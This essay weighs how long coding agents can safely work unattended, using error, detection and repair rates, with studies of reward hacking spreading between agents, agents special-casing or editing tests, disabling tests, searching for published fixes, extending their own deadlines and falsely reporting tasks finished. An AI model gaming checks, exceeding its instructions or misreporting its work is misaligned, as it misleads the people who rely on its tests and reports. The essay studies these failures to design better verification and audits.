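Many long jobs now use teams of agents that read one another's work, so one agent's reward hacking can spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade getting around the tests. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the team's shared record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

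This weakens any check that relies on agreement between agents. Suppose the shop has three agents do the same step and accepts the result if they agree. If each agent independently cheats 7% of the time, all three cheat about 0.03% of the time. That rises to 83% if all three have first seen a cheat accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest success was impossible on every problem, so the rates don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary work. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Starting a new agent may limit the spread of cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for those that had not. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first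 agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

### Protecting the checks

Held-out tests catch the crudest shortcuts. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) held back 30% of the tests for each programming problem, up to a maximum of ten. On problems with clear requirements, no program with memorized answers passed the held-out tests. But three programs by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test with a rule of thumb that did not solve the problem in general. A few programs written without shortcuts failed a held-out test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case.

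Tests held back at random can't catch errors that the full suite would miss. The shop would learn more by holding back tests of feature combinations and awkward prices. It would also need many of them, because if 20 held-out tests all pass, the shop can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of similar tests would fail. If the staff tell the agent which held-out test failed, the agent can work towards passing that one too.

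In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the written task, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored most of the lost performance, though they could still cheat by writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

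Giving the agent a way to stop can also help. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a flawed task for a person and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The migration agent could report a wrong expected value instead of changing correct code to match it. The run would then stop until somebody answered.

Rotating the checks makes memorized answers useless. For example, some graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) generate new inputs each time they run. The shop could compare the old and new billing services on a fresh sample of orders every ten steps. The agent could not fit its code to particular orders, but it could still write code that works only for the kinds of order in the samples. If no sample includes a partial refund, the comparisons will miss any errors in partial refunds. None of these studies measured how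 much rotation helps by itself.

The agent should also be unable to change the grader or its score. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* rebuild each program from its source code and run it from an account that cannot alter the result. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a training system that adds the tests only after the agent has finished and runs them in a fresh environment. These measures prevent tampering, but they can't be used to tell where an answer came from. In early runs of that system, agents searched public websites for the published fix, so the developers also audit the record of each run.

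A billing agent could also get its answers from outside in a less obvious way, by having the new service send every tax calculation to the old one and return the result. The new service would pass the held-out tests and match the old one on every fresh order, even if the agent could not touch the grader. It would then fail when the shop switched the old service off. Running the tests with the old service disconnected would expose the problem, if somebody thought to do it.

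## Lengthening a run by checking more or erring less

With an error rate of 1% and perfect repair, the shop's checks would have to catch about 97% of errors before the agent could safely do all 200 steps alone. The shop can lengthen the safe run by catching more errors or by getting the agent to make fewer. Asking an agent for more tests is easiest, but even the best model's tests missed nearly half of the faults planted in TestSuiteBench. Other kinds of check can catch some of what those tests miss.

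### Tests and answers that already exist

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in early 2026. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

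Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of the effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. Carlini said the verifier had to be "nearly perfect", or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Carlini collected established compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added new tests after seeing what the agents got wrong. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check to block such changes. Nobody approved individual steps, but Carlini kept watching the results and improving the verifier, so the two weeks were not a single unattended run.

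Linux needed a different kind of check because compiling the kernel gives a single pass-or-fail result. With a test suite of hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure, but on the kernel all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, the script could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then fix different bugs in different files.

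A reference program can therefore help fix errors as well as detect them, because it helps locate them. The shop could put only the new tax function into the old billing service and rerun last month's invoices. If they came out differently, the fault would be in the tax function.

The finished compiler still can't compile every project, and the programs it builds run less efficiently than those GCC builds with all optimizations turned off. On one type of processor, Linux needs startup code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes frequently broke something else. By then the main limit seems to have been the agents' ability to repair the code, since the tests exposed the breakages but the agents couldn't get rid of them.

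We can't tell from known failures like these how many errors the tests missed. A program can pass a large test suite and still fail hidden tests, as the compiler in SpecBench did.

Rebuilding known software is close to the best case for this approach. Other people have already written the specification and the tests, and the existing program can supply the right answer for almost any input. The agents had no internet access, but Claude had probably seen a lot of compiler code in training. Willison (2026) summarizes a review of the project in which Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, says that rewriting and translating existing software are becoming natural tasks for AI. The billing migration shares some of these advantages because the old service can supply the right answers, but nobody outside the shop has written tests for its rules.

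### Stating a rule and generating the inputs

An ordinary test gives one input and the expected output. A property-based test instead states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. This test would catch the rounding error in the billing migration:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

invoices = st.lists(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=100_000))

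@given(invoices, invoices)
def test_tax_adds_up(first, second):
    together = invoice_tax(first + second, 0.05, False)
    apart = (invoice_tax(first, 0.05, False)
             + invoice_tax(second, 0.05, False))
    assert together == apart
```

Hypothesis, a Python testing tool, can generate pairs of invoices with prices in cents. If the service rounds the tax on every line, the tax on a combined invoice must equal the sum of the taxes on the two separate invoices. The agent's function breaks this rule when each invoice has one $1.33 item. It charges 7 cents on each invoice, but 13 cents instead of 14 on the combined invoice. Roughly a quarter of random pairs break the rule, and Hypothesis tries 100 pairs by default, so the test would almost certainly fail.

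The rule isn't enough by itself, because a function that always returned zero would also pass, and so would one that rounded every line down. The example with three items at $1.33 and an expected tax of 21 cents would catch both. Neither the rule nor the example would reveal that the new service no longer applied the old 50-cent minimum charge.

Agents can help think of the rules. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, describe an agent that reads a function's name, documentation and code, proposes rules, and tests them with Hypothesis. The agent examined a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values. It tested the rule that every number should be positive and found that some were negative. The maintainers accepted a fix.

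The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues selected 50 to review and found that 56% of the 50 described real bugs, but only 32% described real bugs they would report to the maintainers. One false alarm concerned python-dateutil's function for calculating the date of Easter. For some years in the Julian calendar, it returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ. An agent working unattended would have nobody to ask and might "correct" the function.

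Inputs are easy to generate, but the failures can take a long time to review. When Maaz and colleagues later hired experts to check the most serious reports, each bug took about an hour on average. A model reduced this work by scoring reports on how likely they were to be valid and worth fixing. Of the highest-scoring reports, 86% described real bugs.

### Proving a rule for every input

A sound proof covers every input, whereas a property-based test can miss one that breaks the rule. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

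The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed random inputs to a program and check for crashes. The researchers turned the property each test checked into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and took a few weeks. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes.

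OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them.

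These results apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover errors caused by several threads running at once or by hardware faults. They also don't show that a library gives the right answers. The shop could prove that its tax function never crashes even if the function rounds in the wrong place.

These errors are called logic bugs, in which software breaks the rules it should follow without necessarily crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

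A proof also covers only the code it is about. *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a compression library with proofs for its compression and decompression code. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made the library run out of memory and crash. The error was in the code that reads the file's header, and that code had no proof.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles points out that a mistake in the definitions, or in the model of the machine, can undermine a proof that the checker accepts. The Anthropic project shows one way to test for such mistakes. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The researchers then compared it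 with the standard interpreter on 1.7 million random programs, as OpenNET reports. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the differences, in about 850 programs, were all known edge cases.

For the shop, proving one more rule might barely lengthen the run. Suppose errors fall evenly over the 40 requirements and the tests already catch 80% of those that break the refund rule. A proof would raise that to 100%, but only one error in 40 breaks the rule, so the overall detection rate would rise by half a percentage point. Writing a first test that catches 80% of violations of an unchecked requirement would add two points. A proof is more useful where a rare error would do great harm, such as charging customers twice.

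### A judge that looks for something else

Tests and proofs need precise rules, but a judging model can assess whether a change does what the user asked. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, published in December 2025, describes agents that make changes across thousands of software components. Spotify worries most about changes that pass the tests but are wrong, because reviewers can easily miss them across so many components.

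Before one of Spotify's agents can submit a change, software formats, builds and tests the code. A judging model then compares the change with the user's original instructions. Spotify added the judge because some agents did more than they were asked, such as reorganizing code or disabling unreliable tests. Spotify can't rely on the test suite to catch a disabled test, because disabling a test makes the suite more likely to pass.

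Over thousands of sessions, Spotify's judge rejected about a quarter of the changes, usually because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent then corrected course about half the time. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so we don't know how many rejections were justified or how many errors it missed. The 50% recovery rate is therefore only a rough guide to how often agents repair real errors.

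A rejected change does no harm at Spotify, because the software doesn't submit it. In the billing migration, later steps depend on earlier ones, so a step the agent can't fix would stop the run. If 12.5% of sessions ended this way and a job needed eight successful sessions in a row, about a third of jobs would finish without a person stepping in.

How much a judge adds depends on whether it catches errors that the tests miss. Suppose the tests catch 55% of all errors and a judge catches 50%. At an error rate of 1%, the tests alone allow a run of 11 steps.

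| How the judge's catches relate to the tests' | Errors that at least one of them catches | Longest run at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 55% | 11 steps |
| The judge mostly catches what the tests catch | 60% | 12 steps |
| The judge and the tests miss errors independently | 77.5% | 22 steps |

A judge that shares the agent's mistakes will probably be closer to the middle row. Suppose the agent rounds the tax once because it assumes that all billing services do. A judge running on the same model may assume the same thing, and nothing in the change or the instructions would contradict it, since neither mentions rounding. Spotify's judge was useful because it checked whether the agent had stayed within its instructions, which the tests didn't. The shop's judge would likewise be more useful if it could compare the code with the old service's tax rules.

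### Making fewer errors in the first place

Carlini and Spotify also tried to prevent errors by giving their agents less to read. Carlini's tests printed only a few lines and saved the details to a file, and Spotify's verifiers picked out the most relevant error messages. Neither measured the effect, but Zhao found that longer lists made a model less accurate on the same arithmetic, which suggests that shorter input helps.

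Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

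Each move was a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained only the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which became the input for the next call. No call included a long history, and accuracy per move stayed about the same as the puzzle got longer.

For each move, they sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each answer is wrong with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, a required lead of k votes leads to the wrong choice with probability

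pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Wrong answers usually differ and split the vote, so this is close to a worst case. The table shows the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly, assuming errors are independent.

| Chance that one answer is wrong | One answer per move | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nearly 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | 34% | 99% |

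The model's short answers were wrong roughly once in 1,000 moves, so a lead of three was enough for the system to complete the puzzle without an error.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and sampled another. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Few answers were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that fewer moves had errors in both of their first two votes. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them made such double errors more common.

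This took more than three million model calls. For longer puzzles, the computation needed grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, because the required lead increases slowly. But asking for many moves in each answer quickly becomes impractical, because a vote counts only if every move in it is right or nearly so. At 99.9% accuracy per move and the same required lead, asking for 10,000 moves at a time would take about 22,000 times as much computation as asking for one.

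### Whether a million clean steps refute the claim

The run did have some automatic checks. The format check confirmed, for example, that each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once, but not that a move was legal or correct. We think this refutes the claim that long runs always need high verifier coverage. Even a very long run needs little checking if the error rate is low enough.

But the method needs conditions that most jobs don't meet. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy in advance, so it never had to plan. Each move had one right answer under that strategy, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches. Two correct tax functions will rarely have the same text, so the shop would need tests or a judge to decide which versions agree.

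The right answer must also be more common than any wrong one. Move 10,241 took 18 votes because several answers made the same kind of mistake. The model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and moved disk 13 when only disk 2 could legally move. The right move eventually won, but if most answers make the same mistake, voting makes that mistake more likely. For example, if the agent wrongly rounded the tax once per invoice in 70% of its attempts, a vote with a required lead of three would choose that version 93% of the time.

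Voting removes random slips but not mistakes that most attempts share. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of steps, through random slips on 0.8% and shared mistakes on 0.2%.

| What the shop does | Surviving errors per step | Longest run at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on every step, without tests | 0.2% | 25 steps |
| Uses tests that catch 90% of all errors, without voting | 0.1% | 51 steps |
| Votes and uses tests that catch 90% of shared mistakes | 0.02% | 256 steps |
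| Votes and uses tests that catch 50% of shared mistakes | 0.1% | 51 steps |

With both voting and good tests, the agent would be able to run the whole 200-step migration unattended. The last row may be more realistic, because people often don't test for a rule that the agent also overlooks. Once voting has removed the random slips, the length of the run is limited by how many of the shared mistakes the tests catch.

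Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the agents decided themselves how to split up a problem, and voted on that too. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers correctly every time and six-digit numbers 95% of the time. This reduces the need for a strategy given in advance, but multiplication still has one right answer that a program can easily compare.

### The price of false alarms

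Every check can also reject correct work. If the shop checks after every step and 2% of correct steps cause a false alarm, the chance that a 200-step run finishes without one is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. The run would have four false alarms on average. Running twenty separate checks after every step would have the same effect if each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 steps.

| Chance of a false alarm each time the checks run | No false alarm in 200 steps, checking every step | No false alarm in 200 steps, checking every tenth step |
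|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 90% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 67% |

Checking less often and rerunning failed tests both help if false alarms are random, for example because a test sometimes times out. If a second run has an independent 2% chance of failing, requiring two failures in a row cuts the false alarm rate to 0.04%, and the chance of an uninterrupted 200-step run rises to 92%. But rerunning can hide real errors that appear only some of the time. If the test itself is wrong, it will fail every time and neither remedy will help.

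An agent can resolve some false alarms itself. Spotify's agents recovered from half of their rejections. If an agent resolved false alarms at the same rate without damaging anything, its chance of finishing without a person's help would rise from 1.8% to 13%.

As agents improve, a larger share of alarms will be false. If an agent makes errors in 1% of 10,000 steps, checks that catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct steps will raise 90 real alarms and 198 false ones, so 69% of the alarms are false. If the error rate drops to 0.1%, the real alarms fall to nine and about 96% are false. A person who investigates each alarm will probably start to ignore them. *FalseCrashReducer (2025)* describes this problem with machine-written fuzz tests, where false crash reports make maintainers trust the system less.

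Many of those false crashes occur because a test passes a function an input that the function would never receive in practice. The system described in *FalseCrashReducer* limits the inputs a test can generate. When a crash still occurs, the system examines the code that calls the function to see whether the crash could really happen. The shop could do the same with its property-based tests. If a generated order has a refund dated before its payment, and the checkout software makes such an order impossible, a failure on that order isn't worth stopping the run for.

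Adding a check may not be worthwhile even if its false alarm rate seems low. If errors are spread evenly across the 40 requirements and the agent errs on 1% of steps, a perfect check on one more requirement would catch one error in 4,000 steps. If it also raised a false alarm once in 1,000 steps, about four out of five of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable for a check that prevents double charges, but not for one that detects misaligned columns.

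## Choosing a run length and auditing it

Suppose the shop keeps the checks it has and wants to know how long the agent can work on the billing migration alone. The staff can settle this in seven steps:

1. Sort the requirements by the harm that breaking them would do, and set an acceptable risk for each class.
2. Estimate the error rate p, the detection rate c and the repair rate r.
3. Calculate the longest run for each class and take the shortest.
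4. Find the binding limit, and improve it if the run is too short.
5. Pilot shorter runs and review all the work.
6. Lengthen the runs and audit a random sample of them.
7. Measure again when the model, the task or the verifier changes.

### Setting the acceptable risk

The staff can set the acceptable risk by comparing the expected harm with the cost of supervision. Suppose supervising a run costs $200 and would prevent the harm. If a tax error costs $4,000 to correct, leaving the agent alone saves money only while the chance of one is below 200/4,000, or 5%. The limit is 0.1% for a double charge that costs $200,000 in refunds and lost customers, and 20% for a misaligned column that costs $1,000. These limits count only the shop's own losses, so they should be lower where customers bear some of the harm.

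*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes, as an idea for others to test, that each task should have separate budgets for computing costs, risk and people's attention, and that a run has to stay within all three. A run that is safe and cheap can still be too long if it produces more work than the staff can review.

### Counting errors, catches and repairs

The staff have already estimated p at 1% from the six errors found in 600 reviewed steps. This kind of review requires each step as the agent first wrote it, because later versions no longer contain the errors that the tests caught. Reviewers also miss some errors. If the staff plant 20 known errors among the 600 steps and the reviewers find 16, the reviewers probably find about 80% of the real ones too. The agent would then have made about 7.5 errors rather than six, and p would be 1.25%. The calculations below assume that the reviewers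 missed nothing.

To estimate c, the staff put 100 realistic errors into copies of the code, one at a time, and run the tests. The tests catch 80, so c is 80%. In their work on fault-tolerant computers, Arlat and colleagues recommend choosing faults at random from those expected in operation. They also left out faults that never took effect, about 7% of those injected in a typical experiment. The shop should likewise leave out any planted error that doesn't change what the service does.

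To estimate r, the staff give the agent 40 of the errors that the tests caught to repair, along with the test output it would see in a real run. A person then checks that each error is gone and that nothing else has broken, because a wrong repair can still pass the tests. The agent repairs 38 correctly, so r is 95%.

The staff also have to count steps the same way throughout. Hours are a poor substitute for steps. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. After a few changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features. A one-night limit would have allowed far more steps, and more chances of error, after the changes than before.

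### A length for the migration

With these counts, the agent removes 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, of its errors. The remaining errors occur at a rate of 1% × 0.24, or 0.24% per step, so the agent can run for about 21 steps at 5% risk, according to the run-length formula. The table shows what three improvements would do.

| Change | p | c | r | Longest run at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 80% | 95% | 21 steps |
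| Catch more errors | 1% | 95% | 95% | 53 steps |
| Make half as many errors | 0.5% | 80% | 95% | 43 steps |
| Repair every caught error | 1% | 80% | 100% | 26 steps |

Detection is the main limit here if each of these changes would take the shop about the same effort. If a month of writing tests would raise c only to 90%, the run would be 35 steps, and halving the error rate would be the better investment. The staff should therefore compare improvements they could actually make.

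A low repair rate can limit the run length even when detection is good. Suppose the tests compare monthly totals with the old service's and catch 98 of the 100 planted errors, but don't show which invoice made a total wrong, and the agent completes only 28 of 40 repairs. The longest run is then 16 steps. Perfect detection would add one step and halving the error rate would raise the limit to 33, but raising the repair rate to 95% would raise it to 74. The shop should therefore make the existing tests identify the faulty invoice before it writes new tests.

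Double charges need separate treatment. Even if none of the six errors in 600 steps was a double charge, the double-charge rate could be as high as 0.5% per step at 95% confidence. At that rate, with the same detection and repair rates, a 0.1% risk limit wouldn't allow even one unattended step. The shop can't realistically collect enough steps to fix this, so it needs a control that doesn't depend on the counts, such as a unique key for each charge or approval beforehand.

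The staff also have to decide whether the 5% applies to each run or to the whole migration. If they split the migration into ten runs of 20 steps, each run has just under a 5% chance of leaving an error, but the ten together have a 38% chance of leaving at least one. Stopping between runs lowers that risk only if somebody reviews the work. To bring the risk for the whole migration down to 5%, the reviews would have to catch about 89% of the errors left after the tests and repairs.

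Runs can end earlier than the limit if there is a convenient point for review, such as after the agent writes the tax function and before other code depends on it. Many users seem to want this. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred to check in at key milestones. The most common worry among the 21, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

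### How far to trust the 21 steps

The estimate of 21 steps is based on small counts. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.4% to 2.2% for p, 71% to 87% for c, and 83% to 99% for r. The worst end of each interval would give about six steps, but it is unlikely that all three estimates are that much too optimistic. Combining them as independent estimates gives a 95% range of about 9 to 50 steps. To be 95% confident that the run is not too long, the shop should start with runs of about 10 steps.

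Most of this uncertainty comes from having seen only six errors. If the staff reviewed four times as many steps and found 24 errors in 2,400, the range would narrow to about 12 to 37 steps. Planting four times as many errors would hardly change the range.

Arlat and colleagues likewise carried their uncertainty through to the final result. Under optimistic assumptions, they estimated that their network of four computers would run about 2,000 times as long as a single computer before failing. The confidence limits for this ratio were 800 and 4,000, even though they had tested over 4,000 faults.

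### Piloting and auditing

During the pilot, the agent does 10 steps at a time and a person reviews everything. Software outside the agent should count the steps and stop the run. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours without human help. In three of those runs, after the software shortened the agent's conversation to save space, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline. The extensions were at most 260 seconds, and separate records of the runs showed the correct times.

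Once the runs get longer, the staff can audit a sample. They should choose the runs at random after the work is finished. The reviewers should use evidence that the verifier doesn't have, such as a comparison with the old service. The staff can also inspect runs that look suspicious, but they should leave those out of the failure rate because including them would make it too high.

Audits need many runs to support a strong claim. If runs failed 5% of the time, the chance of 59 clean runs in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 clean runs support a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

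| Claim about the failure rate | Runs needed if all are clean | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A run length that only just meets the 5% limit will almost certainly fail this test. An even chance of 59 clean runs requires a true failure rate close to 1%, and based on the shop's present counts, only runs of about four steps would have a rate that low. The runs also have to be independent. Converting 59 similar invoices provides much less evidence than completing 59 different jobs.

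Claims about the verifier need just as much evidence. Supporting a detection rate above 97.4% takes 115 planted errors if the tests catch them all, and about 180 if the tests miss one. That detection rate wouldn't be enough for the whole migration, because even perfect detection would allow only 103 steps at a repair rate of 95%.

The staff should rerun the planted errors after every change to the model or the tests, which a program can do automatically. Updating p takes more work. Suppose they review another 600 steps after switching models and treat 11 or more errors as a sign that p has risen above 1%. They would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and miss a doubling of the error rate about a third of the time. After a change of model, returning to the pilot length is safer than assuming the old estimate still holds.

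### Gorman's objection

Gorman attributes most stories of successful long runs to silent failures, and also suspects that some owners guide their agents without realizing it, much as people's unconscious cues let the horse Clever Hans appear to do arithmetic. When the agent probably did work alone, Gorman says, mutation testing usually shows a high chance that the code is broken without anyone knowing. Gorman cites two well-known experiments by the teams behind Cursor and Claude Code, which produced a web browser and a C compiler that "didn't work".

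This could happen with the shop's own figures. If the agent errs on 1% of steps and the tests miss 20% of errors, a third of 200-step runs will contain at least one error that no test catches, and the owner would see those runs pass like the others.

However, Gorman's conclusion is stronger than the cited evidence supports. Mutation testing can show that the tests would miss a fault, but not that the code contains one. An agent that rarely makes mistakes can write correct code even if the tests are poor. Gorman also gives no figures for how often mutation testing found a problem.

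The compiler could build a working version of Linux, and Carlini published its known failures, so they weren't silent. Because Carlini kept improving the tests, the experiment can't show what happens without supervision.

Gorman's claim that agents often report success when they have failed is better supported. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026) reports a related complaint. Horthy's company, HumanLayer, tried leaving coding agents unattended, but the trial failed. Horthy argues that such agents still turn healthy code into code nobody can maintain.

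MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark described in Import AI (2026), is evidence on the other side. Agents wrote their own version of a program from scratch, and could run the original to see its output. As with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the work could be checked against something outside the agent. We think Gorman's objection is strong for new software that only the agent's own tests check, but much weaker where an independent standard covers nearly everything that matters.

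An audit could settle the question for a given kind of work. An independent auditor would choose at least 59 jobs before any of them started and include any runs that were later abandoned. The audit would need logs showing that nobody guided the agent. Reviewers would then look for errors without relying on the agent's tests, and would count runs that stopped and reported a problem separately from runs that failed silently.

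The auditors should also plant some known errors, because finding nothing means little if the reviewers often miss errors. If they find the errors in only 80% of the faulty runs, it takes 74 clean runs instead of 59 to support the claim that the silent failure rate is below 5%. We know of no published audit like this for ordinary software.

### How long people leave agents alone

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions. Anthropic timed each turn in its coding tool, Claude Code, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to 45 minutes in the three months to early January 2026.

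People change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

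EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives newer figures from OpenAI's research staff on longer tasks. Of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents completed 35% without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks of this length in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

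People mostly correct an agent after it stops, rather than by interrupting it. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted at most about 5% of turns, but once the agent had stopped, they corrected it after roughly 46% of their prompts. A longer run would postpone those corrections.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true of their ability to finish tasks, but the data can't show that longer runs would be safe. The data don't include errors left in the work, and users won't interrupt over errors they don't notice. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with an error that Claude overlooked would count as a success.

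People may also intervene less because they check less. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would struggle to tell afterwards whether a run was safe.

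*SWE-chat* comes closer to measuring safety. When users relied entirely on the agent to write code, it introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the lack of human involvement may not be the cause.

A low average rate of irreversible actions can also add up to a high risk over a long run. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions on its public platform were irreversible. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, a run of 200 actions would have an 80% chance of including at least one.

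### Signs that a run is too long

The shop should return to 10-step runs and look for the cause if any of these appear:

- Audits find too many bad runs. If the true failure rate is 5%, three or more bad runs in 20 will occur about 8% of the time, and four or more less than 2%.
- The tests catch too few errors. At the measured rates they should catch about four in 500 steps, and catching none would have only a 2% chance. The agent may have improved, but the tests may also have stopped running.
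- Errors are more common late in a run than early on, or later steps need more attempts to pass.
- The agent changes tests, tolerances or expected values, or edits files that the job doesn't involve.
- The agent reports that it has finished although required items are missing.
- Staff often have to restart sessions that have become long or confused, as 37% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues did.
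- Staff approve larger changes in less time.
- The agent keeps trying without getting any more tests to pass. Bhati recommends stopping or calling a person at that point, citing SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long tasks. Attempts there used 27 million tokens on average, no agent solved more than 30% of the tasks on its first attempt, and 13.8% of attempts involved reward hacking.
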